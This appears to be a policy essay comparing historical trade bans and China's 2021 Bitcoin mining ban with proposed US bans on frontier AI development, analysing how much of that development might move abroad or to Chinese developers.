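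Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols in the votes on ending them. The 1850 vote also split strongly by party. In MacMillan's breakdown, 79 percent of the Liberals and Whigs who voted wanted to continue the patrols, compared with 27 percent of the Protectionists, the Conservatives who opposed free trade. Because the government's survival was at stake, some of those Whigs may have voted more to keep Palmerston and Russell in office than to keep the patrols.

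Kaufmann and Pape attribute the campaign's length to British domestic politics. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement. They saw slavery as part of a wider corruption at home, along with the aristocracy and the established Church, and feared that God would punish England for it, so they were willing to make heavy sacrifices. The three largest Dissenting churches had only about 6 percent of the adult population in the mid-1830s, but the two main parties were so evenly matched that neither could risk losing their votes. From 1835 governments gave way to the abolitionists unless a larger movement opposed them, which happened only once, over the sugar duties.

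Habit and prestige also helped. The Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821, and ministers did not want to be seen to fail. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the lack of help from other countries may have strengthened British resolve. Partners in a joint effort tend to quarrel over who is doing too much, whereas a country acting alone can treat the burden as a source of national pride.

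Kaufmann and Pape also find that transnational persuasion "played virtually no role" in moving Britain to act. American activists had a slight influence on the first British abolitionists and none on their later victories, and links with France did the movement more harm than good. They attribute other countries' actions mostly to British coercion.

Matthew Mason gives changed opinion a larger role in his article in the 2009 journal issue that Miller introduced. He finds that by the nineteenth century even statesmen whose countries still took part in the trade condemned it in public, while privately helping smugglers land hundreds of thousands of captives. He attributes the public condemnation to British power and to a moral revulsion that had spread around the Atlantic. His evidence suggests that changed opinion affected governments' public statements long before it affected their actions.

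Other countries' opposition to the trade did have some influence in Brazil. Paulino told the deputies that the rest of the civilised world now opposed the trade, and asked, "can we resist the torrent?" He was defending a decision that British guns had forced on him, so he had reason to present it as a matter of principle. But Britain's legal case in July 1850 was doubtful, and Brazil still could not find another government willing to take its side.

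## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining. Like Britain in 1807, it led the world in the activity it banned and did not wait for other countries to join. Bitcoin is a digital currency that no government issues. Miners run specialised chips that make trillions of guesses a second, and whoever first finds a valid answer earns newly issued coins and users' fees. Bitcoin's records are public, so anyone can estimate the network's total guessing rate, which miners state in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second.

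### The measures of May to September 2021

For years local officials in China had welcomed miners. As Michigan Public's *How the U.S. benefits when China turns its back on Bitcoin* (2022) explains, miners bought power that the grid could not carry to the cities from remote dams and wind farms. The central government restricted Bitcoin trading but left mining alone.

On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called on officials to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin", according to the State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021). *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, says the authorities had linked mining to a surge in illicit coal extraction, which endangered lives and undermined the country's climate goals.

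Regional governments acted first. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) describes one region that proposed tough penalties within a week, having already opened a platform where the public could report miners. In June, Xinjiang and Sichuan, two of the main mining regions, ordered mining sites to shut down. The People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions* (2021) records that the central bank also summoned banks and payment companies, which promised to cut off money for trading in virtual currencies.

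The national rules followed on 24 September, when eleven government bodies issued a notice. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the notice prohibited new mining projects, barred power companies from supplying miners, and made preventing new projects part of the state's assessment of local governments on saving energy. Existing projects had to close within a time limit and pay special electricity prices until they did, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). The notice also prohibited passing off a mine as a data centre.

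China therefore acted against the miners' suppliers, whereas the Commons committee of 1842 had refused to act against merchants who sold goods to slave traders. But China left owners free to sell their mining machines abroad or ship them out.

### Where the computing went

The table gives the standard estimates of each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining, in percent. They come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at Cambridge University.

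| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 4.1 | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4 | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share of Bitcoin mining was falling well before the ban. The American and Kazakh shares were already growing fast, so the ban did not cause all of their later gains.

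The world's total hash rate dropped sharply and then recovered. The Cambridge centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point at 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, but single-day estimates vary with miners' luck, and this one exaggerates the fall. Rauchs (2021) gives a better guide in *Geographic shift*, finding that the total fell by 38 percent in June and regained 20 percent over July and August. By 21 December, seven months after the committee's announcement and just under six after the low point, it was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a new high of 248 EH/s.

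The total alone gives the before-and-after ratio, because if the world total returns to its old level, the rise abroad must equal the fall in China. The ratio was therefore close to 100 percent by December, and higher by February. In August it was still much lower. Take the total before the ban as 100. It fell to 62 and then grew to about 74, with no reported mining in China:

if China's share was still 46 percent when the ban came: (74.4 − 54) ÷ 46 = 44 percent

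if it had slipped to 38 percent, as the size of the June fall suggests: (74.4 − 62) ÷ 38 = 33 percent

As with the slave trade, some of the growth abroad would have happened without the ban. In 2021 one North American mining company told The Information that it would add 100,000 new machines within a year, or about 10 EH/s. That is almost a fifth of the increase in American hash rate between January 2021 and January 2022.

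### Why the total recovered

Bitcoin mining recovered from China's ban much faster than the slave trade made up for Britain's withdrawal, partly because the Bitcoin network pays out nearly the same number of coins however many machines are running. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* why this leads mining to recover after a ban. Suppose 100 identical machines share $1,000 a day, so each earns $10. If a ban switches off 40 of them, the other 60 earn $16.67 each. Mining is now more profitable everywhere else, so owners add machines until each earns $10 again, which happens when 100 are running. Unless the ban permanently lowers the price of Bitcoin, the total should return to its earlier level.

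Later events fit this account. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that the world's total hashrate fell by 12 percent between December 2025 and mid-2026, mainly because the price of Bitcoin had halved since October 2025 and many older machines no longer earned enough to cover their electricity. Some mining companies were also moving their money into AI computing.

In 2021 the fastest way to add machines outside China was to buy or move the ones that China had switched off. Owners who needed cash sold theirs, and Forkast reports that the price of Bitmain's S19, a leading model, fell from $6,176 to $4,632 in eight days. Buyers abroad could then get the same machines for a quarter less, an example of the price channel. The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders* (2021) reports that Bitmain, the Beijing company that made the S19,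 reacted by suspending its own sales worldwide.

Other owners moved their machines. The mining company Bit Digital had 35,090 machines in China on 30 April and 9,484 two months later, according to The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US*. It sold about 11,000, partly because some were unsuitable for the long journey. By the end of June another 14,500 were on their way to the United States or waiting to be installed there, but the number running there had not changed. The company hoped to have the rest in North America by the end of September, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021).

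Miners were used to moving. Before the ban, many took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 percent to 61 percent within one season. The main obstacles to moving abroad were shipping costs, import rules and a shortage of sites with enough power. Compute North, a company with about a dozen employees that housed other people's machines in shipping containers in a Nebraska field, doubled in size in the summer of 2021.

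One Chinese miner told NPR that he preferred the United States despite its higher costs because other governments might seize his machines.

### What happened in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan was closer and had cheap coal power. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023), based on three months of fieldwork, describes trucks full of machines crossing the border from China. A sales manager at one large mining company said he had received dozens of calls a day from China.

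Kazakhstan's old power grid could not cope with the growth in electricity use, which was normally 1 or 2 percent a year but reached 8 percent in 2021. On 25 January 2022 a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan for about twelve hours. The government told most miners to stop, and by mid-March it had closed 106 sites, 51 of them as illegal. Enforcement had been perverse before that. One owner who declared her small sites and paid the tax was shut down, and a policeman laughed and told her she should not have declared them, while undeclared sites she knew of carried on.

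By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries, with a hashrate of about 15 EH/s, or 1.6 percent of the world total. Norway and Ethiopia have since restricted new mines too. The world total still grew to more than four times its February 2022 high by the end of 2025, because miners could always find another country with cheap power.

### Hidden mining in China

Reported mining in China stayed at zero for only two months. In September 2021 the Cambridge centre's data showed 30 EH/s of mining there, or 22 percent of the world total. Nobody could have secretly built that much capacity in a month. The centre thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept working through the summer and disguised their location.

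Miners in China could hide their location because of how the centre estimates each country's share. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing and share the earnings. Four pools, with about 37 percent of the network's computing, gave the centre the locations of their members' internet addresses. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany therefore appears to be in Germany. The centre's estimates gave Germany and Ireland a combined 9 percent of the world total in August 2021, although it knows of no significant mining in either country. By January 2022 their combined share had fallen to 5 percent, which fits the centre's suggestion that miners in China had grown confident enough to switch to servers closer to home.

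Internet addresses are therefore unreliable evidence of where mining takes place, just as slave ships' papers were unreliable evidence of their nationality. The American figures for June to August imply a world total of about 121 EH/s in August. If the 30 EH/s that reappeared in China in September had been running all along, about a quarter of the August total was hidden Chinese mining credited to other countries. Much of the early gain abroad would then not have been real, and the August ratio of 33 to 44 percent would be too high. The December ratio avoids this problem because it depends only on the public total.

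The centre has not updated its map since January 2022. The mining company Luxor publishes newer estimates through its data service, Hashrate Index, which combines data on mining pools, the trade in machines and the software they run (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). These estimates are not strictly comparable with the centre's. Hashrate Index put China at 14 percent of the world's mining power in late 2025, or 145 EH/s, behind the United States and Russia. CryptoQuant, another data company, estimated 15 to 20 percent, according to a Reuters report reproduced by LexisNexis (2025).

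Much of this mining is probably in Xinjiang, which has cheap energy and plenty of empty land. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports claims from several people in the trade that dealers were sending large batches of machines there, but TheEnergyMag could not verify them. GulfBase's version of the Reuters report (2025) adds that miners were taking advantage of a data centre boom in some energy-rich provinces.

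In December 2025 a former co-chair of Canaan, which makes mining machines, said that inspections in Xinjiang had taken 100 EH/s offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) estimated the loss at nearer 20 EH/s. The pools' figures showed the steepest falls in pools that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had forced miners to cut their power use. TheEnergyMag also thought that the authorities had tolerated remote mines until some operators boasted about them on social media.

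In February 2026 the government replaced the central bank's 2021 notice with a stricter one. It again ordered existing mines to close, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and barred manufacturers from selling mining machines within China, according to ChainCatcher. Philpot's estimate for China in mid-2026 was 115 EH/s, or 12 percent of the world total. China's figure had fallen by a fifth since late 2025, compared with about 9 percent for the world total, so enforcement may have had some effect. But China was still the third-largest mining country five years after the ban.

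The ban had some success at home. China's share of Bitcoin mining is now about a quarter of what it was in April 2021, though part of that decline was already under way, and mining presumably puts less strain on the country's power grid and banks. But the ban may have harmed the climate, because miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower. The Cambridge centre cites research suggesting that the ban increased Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

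### What mining can and cannot tell us about AI

The mining ban is good evidence that chips can cross borders quickly when their owners are free to move them and someone abroad has space and electricity for them. But mining took over half a year to recover, even though the machines fit in shipping containers. Moving the chips for frontier training would probably take longer.

Few kinds of computing are as easy to move as Bitcoin mining. Each machine does the same simple calculation on its own, so a thousand machines spread over ten small sites earn about as much as a thousand at one site, if the power costs the same. The sites also need few staff. Frontier AI development is harder to move, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which in practice requires large sites with fast connections, and because the researchers are hard to replace. The most advanced AI chips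 are also subject to American export controls. China's miners faced customs paperwork, but no foreign government tried to keep their machines out, though Kazakhstan objected later, when its power ran short.

These differences suggest that relocation would be slower and less complete after a ban on frontier AI than it was after the mining ban. They are weaker evidence of how developers already abroad, with their own chips and staff, would respond. Bitcoin's fixed payout automatically drew in miners to replace those who shut down, and AI has no equivalent. Foreign developers might win the banned companies' customers, but their spending on training would still depend on their own funds and chips and on their governments.

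A large AI training run would also be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine. The mines that survived in China were mostly small and scattered, or looked like ordinary data centres. A large run is difficult to split across many small sites, though it could still pass for ordinary data centre work.

Bitcoin's records provide a running total of the world's mining, but nobody publishes one for AI training. Observers could see within days how much mining had stopped in June 2021, and by December they knew that it had come back. After a ban on frontier AI, they would have to estimate the fall in training at home and the rise abroad from chip sales, power use and whatever developers chose to disclose.

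## A United States ban on frontier AI: what could leave the country

After China banned Bitcoin mining, miners could sell their machines abroad or ship them out, and global mining recovered within seven months. Frontier AI development would be much harder to move out of the United States after a ban. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, and two bills in Congress, neither of which has become law, would stop some or all of their most advanced work.

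### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the first bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. The sponsors released only a summary that day. They introduced the bill on 23 September, and its full text is public as S. 5493.

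The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between the bill's summary and the bill itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes models already on sale. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

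A second prohibition is much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

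The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If a court agreed, the bill would ban the models that American companies already run, as well as future ones. This matters for relocation because the bill would outlaw possession, so a company could not stop training and keep its best model in storage until the politics changed.

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

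That threshold is well below the frontier. Suppose that a modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and that a developer has 10,000 of them:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

Frontier developers use many more chips for much longer, so the pause would also stop a good deal of smaller work.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. Reason points out that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The bill would impose these severe penalties from the start, whereas Parliament began with fines in 1807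 and did not threaten slave traders with transportation until 1811.

### How far the ban would reach abroad

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also mentions coordination with allies and export controls. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the aim as preventing superintelligence from being built anywhere in the world. But the American ban would not wait for those agreements. Parliament likewise asked the king to approach foreign powers in 1806, then went ahead without them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international deal.

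The ban on funding resembles the 1806 Act, which barred British subjects from putting money into foreign slaving voyages. Applying the rest of the ban to Americans abroad would be harder. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and a foreign subsidiary is legally a separate company from its parent. Google DeepMind, for instance, has its headquarters in London, but Congress could still reach its work by penalising Google for paying for it, without claiming power over British territory. Clear wording on conduct abroad would help, since until 1843 a British merchant could escape Britain's 1824 law against slaving by moving to Havana.

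The bill's prospects are poor for now. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced it. President Trump said the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican votes. The current bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

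### The data centre moratorium

The second bill is older and in one respect tougher. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a joint effort with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. This bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

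The moratorium would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres. The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high power per server rack or liquid cooling. The moratorium would not ban any training run, so developers could keep training on the chips they had. But they could not expand a site, and replacing old chips with better ones might count as an upgrade. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

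The freeze would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that the federal government reviews AI products before release and that workers share in the gains from AI. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills or worsening climate change, let local communities reject data centres, and ensure that the jobs data centres create are union jobs.

Section 4 deals with leakage by ordering the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of chips, computers, and networking and storage equipment to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The export ban covers equipment for AI data centres or for training or deploying AI at scale. The United States has not passed the listed laws, so hardly any country would qualify at first. Even an ally with strict AI safety rules might not qualify if it had no rule on union jobs or local consent, depending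 on how the commerce secretary read "comparable".

Without that section, a building freeze could send a lot of computing abroad. American companies could build in other countries, and lower prices would help foreign developers buy the chips that American companies no longer bought. The Commons committee of 1842 declined to restrict sales to slave dealers partly because it expected foreigners to supply them instead. Section 4 rests on the assumption that foreign suppliers could not easily replace American ones, which may be true for chips but was not true for the cotton cloth sold to slave dealers.

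### Where the chips are

To predict relocation, it would help to know how much of each frontier developer's compute is already outside the United States, but no complete public count exists. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a large part of it is in the United States, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the main providers of data centres and have almost all of their AI sites there. The essay reports finding no good estimates of where every frontier company's compute is, and bases its claim mainly on planned data centres.

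Companies are building some of their AI data centres in the Middle East, with Saudi Arabia among the possible hosts. The Biden administration tried to limit this with a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but that rule is no longer in force.

An American company's data center in the Gulf would be an obvious place to continue frontier AI development after a ban. It would already have power and chips, and export controls on new shipments would not remove those chips. But the company would still have offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States, so the American government could punish it for what happened in the Gulf. The government would find it harder to act against a data center that a Saudi company owned and rented out.

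The developers are more concentrated than the chips. The main rivals to the American companies are in China. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in France, which shows that people trained in American-owned laboratories can start a company elsewhere, but not that such a company can reach the frontier.

### Whether an American company could move

Redwood's essay argues that the president could stop a frontier company from leaving and probably would. To escape American control completely, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Renting from an American cloud provider would not be enough, because the government could order the provider to cut the company off.

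The president already has legal tools to restrict what leaves the country. The Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of sensitive goods, cover AI chips, even when a company is shipping its own chips abroad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. People who defy these controls can go to prison. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, so the president could act while Congress was still debating a ban.

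A company could not leave secretly either. It would need to move hundreds or thousands of staff and, by Redwood's estimate, millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time. Banks, shipping firms and cloud providers that helped would also be breaking the law. Redwood concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave to prevent regulation.

The emergency law is one weak point, because it requires a foreign threat and an American company fleeing an American ban is an odd example of one. The courts also ruled against the tariffs Trump imposed under that law. Redwood replies that presidents have interpreted "threat" broadly, and that the tariffs were taxes whereas a freeze is an outright restriction. The second point seems sound, but no court has tested the law on a case like this. The export rules are a stronger legal basis, at least for chips.

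A more serious objection is that the government might not want to use its powers. The administration calls AI dominance a "national security imperative" but has been lenient about chip exports, including to China. Redwood answers that chip sales earn money for American companies and make other countries reliant on them. The government can also stop such sales later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

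That is a good answer in ordinary times, but a ban would change the government's motives. Much of Redwood's evidence for political will concerns keeping America's lead in AI, and a government that banned frontier development would have given up on extending it. It would have a new reason to block departures, because it would make little sense to threaten people with 20 years in prison for a training run in Texas and then let them do it in Riyadh. But a president who disliked the ban could choose not to use most of these powers, and Spain's ban on its own slave trade achieved little because officials did not want to enforce it. Section 4 of the moratorium bill would at least require the commerce secretary to act.

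### Chips, sites and power

A company that could not take its chips abroad might abandon them and start again there, but it would need new chips and enough electricity to run them. Redwood argues that the American government could press chip manufacturers not to supply it, because they depend on American equipment and software. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a million chips need 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Few countries have that much spare power at one site. Kazakhstan's grid could not cope with the Bitcoin miners who arrived in 2021, even though they could spread their machines over many small sites.

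Gradual relocation before a ban is a bigger risk than a sudden move after one. Chips become outdated within a few years, so where companies install the next ones will eventually matter more than where today's are. A developer that expected a ban could put more of its new capacity abroad each year, and each step would be lawful if the export rules allowed it. Slave traders had about twenty years of parliamentary debate in which to prepare, while AI developers have had the text of one bill since March 2026 and of the other since September. Redwood thinks even a gradual move would provoke a substantial government backlash. It might, but a new data centre in the Gulf does not look like an escape when a company announces it, and the current administration has other reasons to approve of such projects.

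### Staff, money and model weights

Engineers are free to take jobs abroad. Redwood accepts that they could leave with their private money, but doubts that the knowledge in their heads would be enough to compete with American companies. After a ban, though, there would be no lawful American frontier companies to compete with. For leakage to occur, the engineers would only need to help a foreign developer get further than it would have alone.

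Cuban merchants learned the slave trade from the British and Americans who were leaving it, which suggests that this kind of help matters. Skilled staff leaving the United States could similarly teach a developer abroad that already had chips. This would be slower than moving a whole company, but much harder for the American government to stop.

Some staff would not want to leave the country. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. It is hard to tell how common their view is, because employees who disagree have little reason to issue a statement.

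Money is easier to control. Any large international bank needs access to the American financial system, so it could not serve a company that the United States had sanctioned. The company would struggle even to pay salaries. American investors also supply more than half of the world's venture capital. Britain either never had this much control over finance or never used it. Parliament did not make it illegal for London firms to accept a slave trader's bills. But the American government would need to act against investors in foreign developers as well as investors in the departing company. Otherwise investors could move capital abroad by selling their American shares and buying foreign ones, even if no company moved.

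The model is the easiest thing to move. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Redwood says that moving this intellectual property would be illegal and probably detectable, since a very capable model would appear without a long training run. The missing training run might expose a company that ran the model openly. A foreign government or developer that used a copy in private would be harder to catch, and could train its own model on the copy's answers. If the bill outlawed possession of existing models, their owners would also have a reason to get copies out before the law took effect. Copies of open-weight models are already abroad.

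The new owner of a stolen or smuggled model can run it and adapt it, but needs chips and skilled staff to produce a better one. Today's capabilities could therefore move abroad quickly through copied weights, but the ability to go beyond them would move much more slowly.

### Which of the slavers' evasions would still work

Owners in Havana could replace a slave ship's Spanish flag with Portuguese papers in an afternoon, which put the ship under another country's law. If an AI developer registered a new parent company in Dubai, its data centre in Texas would remain under American law. Re-registering would work only for sites already abroad. Even there, the United States claims control over its chips wherever they go, a control Britain did not have over ships, and its export rules also cover "reexport" from one foreign country to another.

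Disguise has a closer counterpart. Liverpool slavers posed as ordinary traders, and a developer could likewise claim to be running a model for customers while training a new one on the same chips. A data centre, with its power lines and cooling plant, is too large to hide, but an inspector can learn little from its size about the computation inside. An inspector would also find no equivalent of the 55 dozen padlocks that condemned the *Comercio de Rio*, since the same equipment does lawful and unlawful work.

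Owners also spread their risk over three or four ships. A frontier run is hard to split up like that, and the size of the data centre it needs makes a ban hard to evade. Evasion would be much easier for a run near the pause's threshold. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 15 megawatts, which is below the moratorium bill's 20-megawatt test, although the site could still qualify under the other test if its owner was developing AI at scale. A few smuggled batches would supply enough chips.

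The crew was a slaver's greatest weakness after 1811, because sailors who informed on their officers escaped punishment. A large training run also needs many people who know what it is, and some of them may agree with the ban and report the run. The "corporate death penalty" should make executives more cautious, though it would not deter people using a shell company with no assets.

The two bills treat suppliers more strictly than British law did. The case against Pedro de Zulueta depended on what he knew, whereas Section 4 would let officials refuse exports based on the destination country and how the hardware would be used. Officials would still have to work out whether a buyer meant to use ordinary servers for AI, but they could do so before the goods left, without having to prove a crime afterwards.

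### A ban by a country with few developers

Smaller AI powers are considering bans too. British lawmakers have proposed banning the development of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One supporter warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

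A country's share of an activity limits what its ban can achieve, even if none of the activity moves elsewhere. If Britain banned frontier AI development today, it would be in something like Denmark's position in 1803, when the Danish ban on the slave trade took effect. Ships from Denmark and the Baltic states carried about 2 percent of the captives who left Africa in 1776–1800, so the trade would have shrunk by only about 2 percent if nobody had replaced them. Britain carried 37 percent, so its ban could achieve far more even if much of its trade moved to other countries' ships.

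Relocation would also be easier from Britain than from the United States. Google could move DeepMind's researchers from London to California, where they would keep the same employer and access to its chips. An American company has no comparable place to go, which is one reason Redwood's argument would not apply to other countries.

A small country's ban could still persuade larger ones to follow, but the Danish example is discouraging, since Britain took another fifteen years to act. A more practical benefit is that developers leaving the United States would have one fewer place to go. To relocate, a frontier developer would need a country with enough power and skilled staff and a government willing to resist American pressure. Few countries qualify, so a British ban on superintelligence would matter more to such a company than Britain's share of AI development suggests. The moratorium bill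 would give countries another reason to pass such bans, because only those with comparable laws could keep buying American chips for AI.

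## A United States ban on frontier AI: what developers in China would do

After 1807, most of the remaining slave trade belonged to Portuguese and Brazilian merchants, who already had their own ships, ports and customers. Chinese AI developers would be in a similar position after an American ban. Development in China would continue even if no American company moved there, because Chinese companies already train models that are only months behind the American ones.

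Chinese developers' progress would count as leakage only if the ban caused it. They would go on improving their models without a ban, just as the Brazilian trade was growing before Britain withdrew. If the ban did not change their pace, leakage would be zero, but they would still overtake an American industry that had stopped. Politicians who warn about losing the race are usually talking about China taking the lead. Leakage depends instead on whether a ban would make Chinese developers faster or slower.

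### How far behind Chinese developers are

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the American lead over China in AI at four to nine months. Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser to President Biden, put it at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang gives six to nine months in *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution magazine Freedom Frequency. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens its controls.

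One such estimate, in a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the Chinese company Moonshot six months behind American developers. It uses an index from Epoch AI, a research group, that combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162. The first American model to beat that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April.

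This method compares only released models. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so the real lead may be longer than the public one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. That gap is hard to convert into months because scores bunch together once most models can answer most of a test's questions.

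China also has more companies near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. An expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* said Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out in July. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are other major Chinese developers.

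Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on China, top Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is a chief constraint on their models and blame American export controls for it. China has plenty of cheap electricity but cannot make enough advanced chips.

Wang writes that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. China would be further behind if it had only Chinese chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

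### What Chinese developers get from American ones

Chinese developers make up some of the difference with American chips and models. The policy paper cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips the United States bans from sale to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, a practice export law does not prevent. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the government to act against them, but other American sources make similar complaints.

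tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, sort Chinese capability into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models. They argue that the present gap can't tell us what would happen if American companies slowed down. A follower that relies on the leader's work might stay six months behind for years, and so might a fully independent rival.

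Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Without those answers, the developer would have to pay experts to write examples or find good solutions by long trial and error on its own chips. The new model can get close to the stronger one on the kinds of questions it has seen, but copying answers helps much less with surpassing it.

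Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and the White House's science and technology office has published a memo on it. Anthropic suggests that Congress clarify the law to make the practice plainly illegal.

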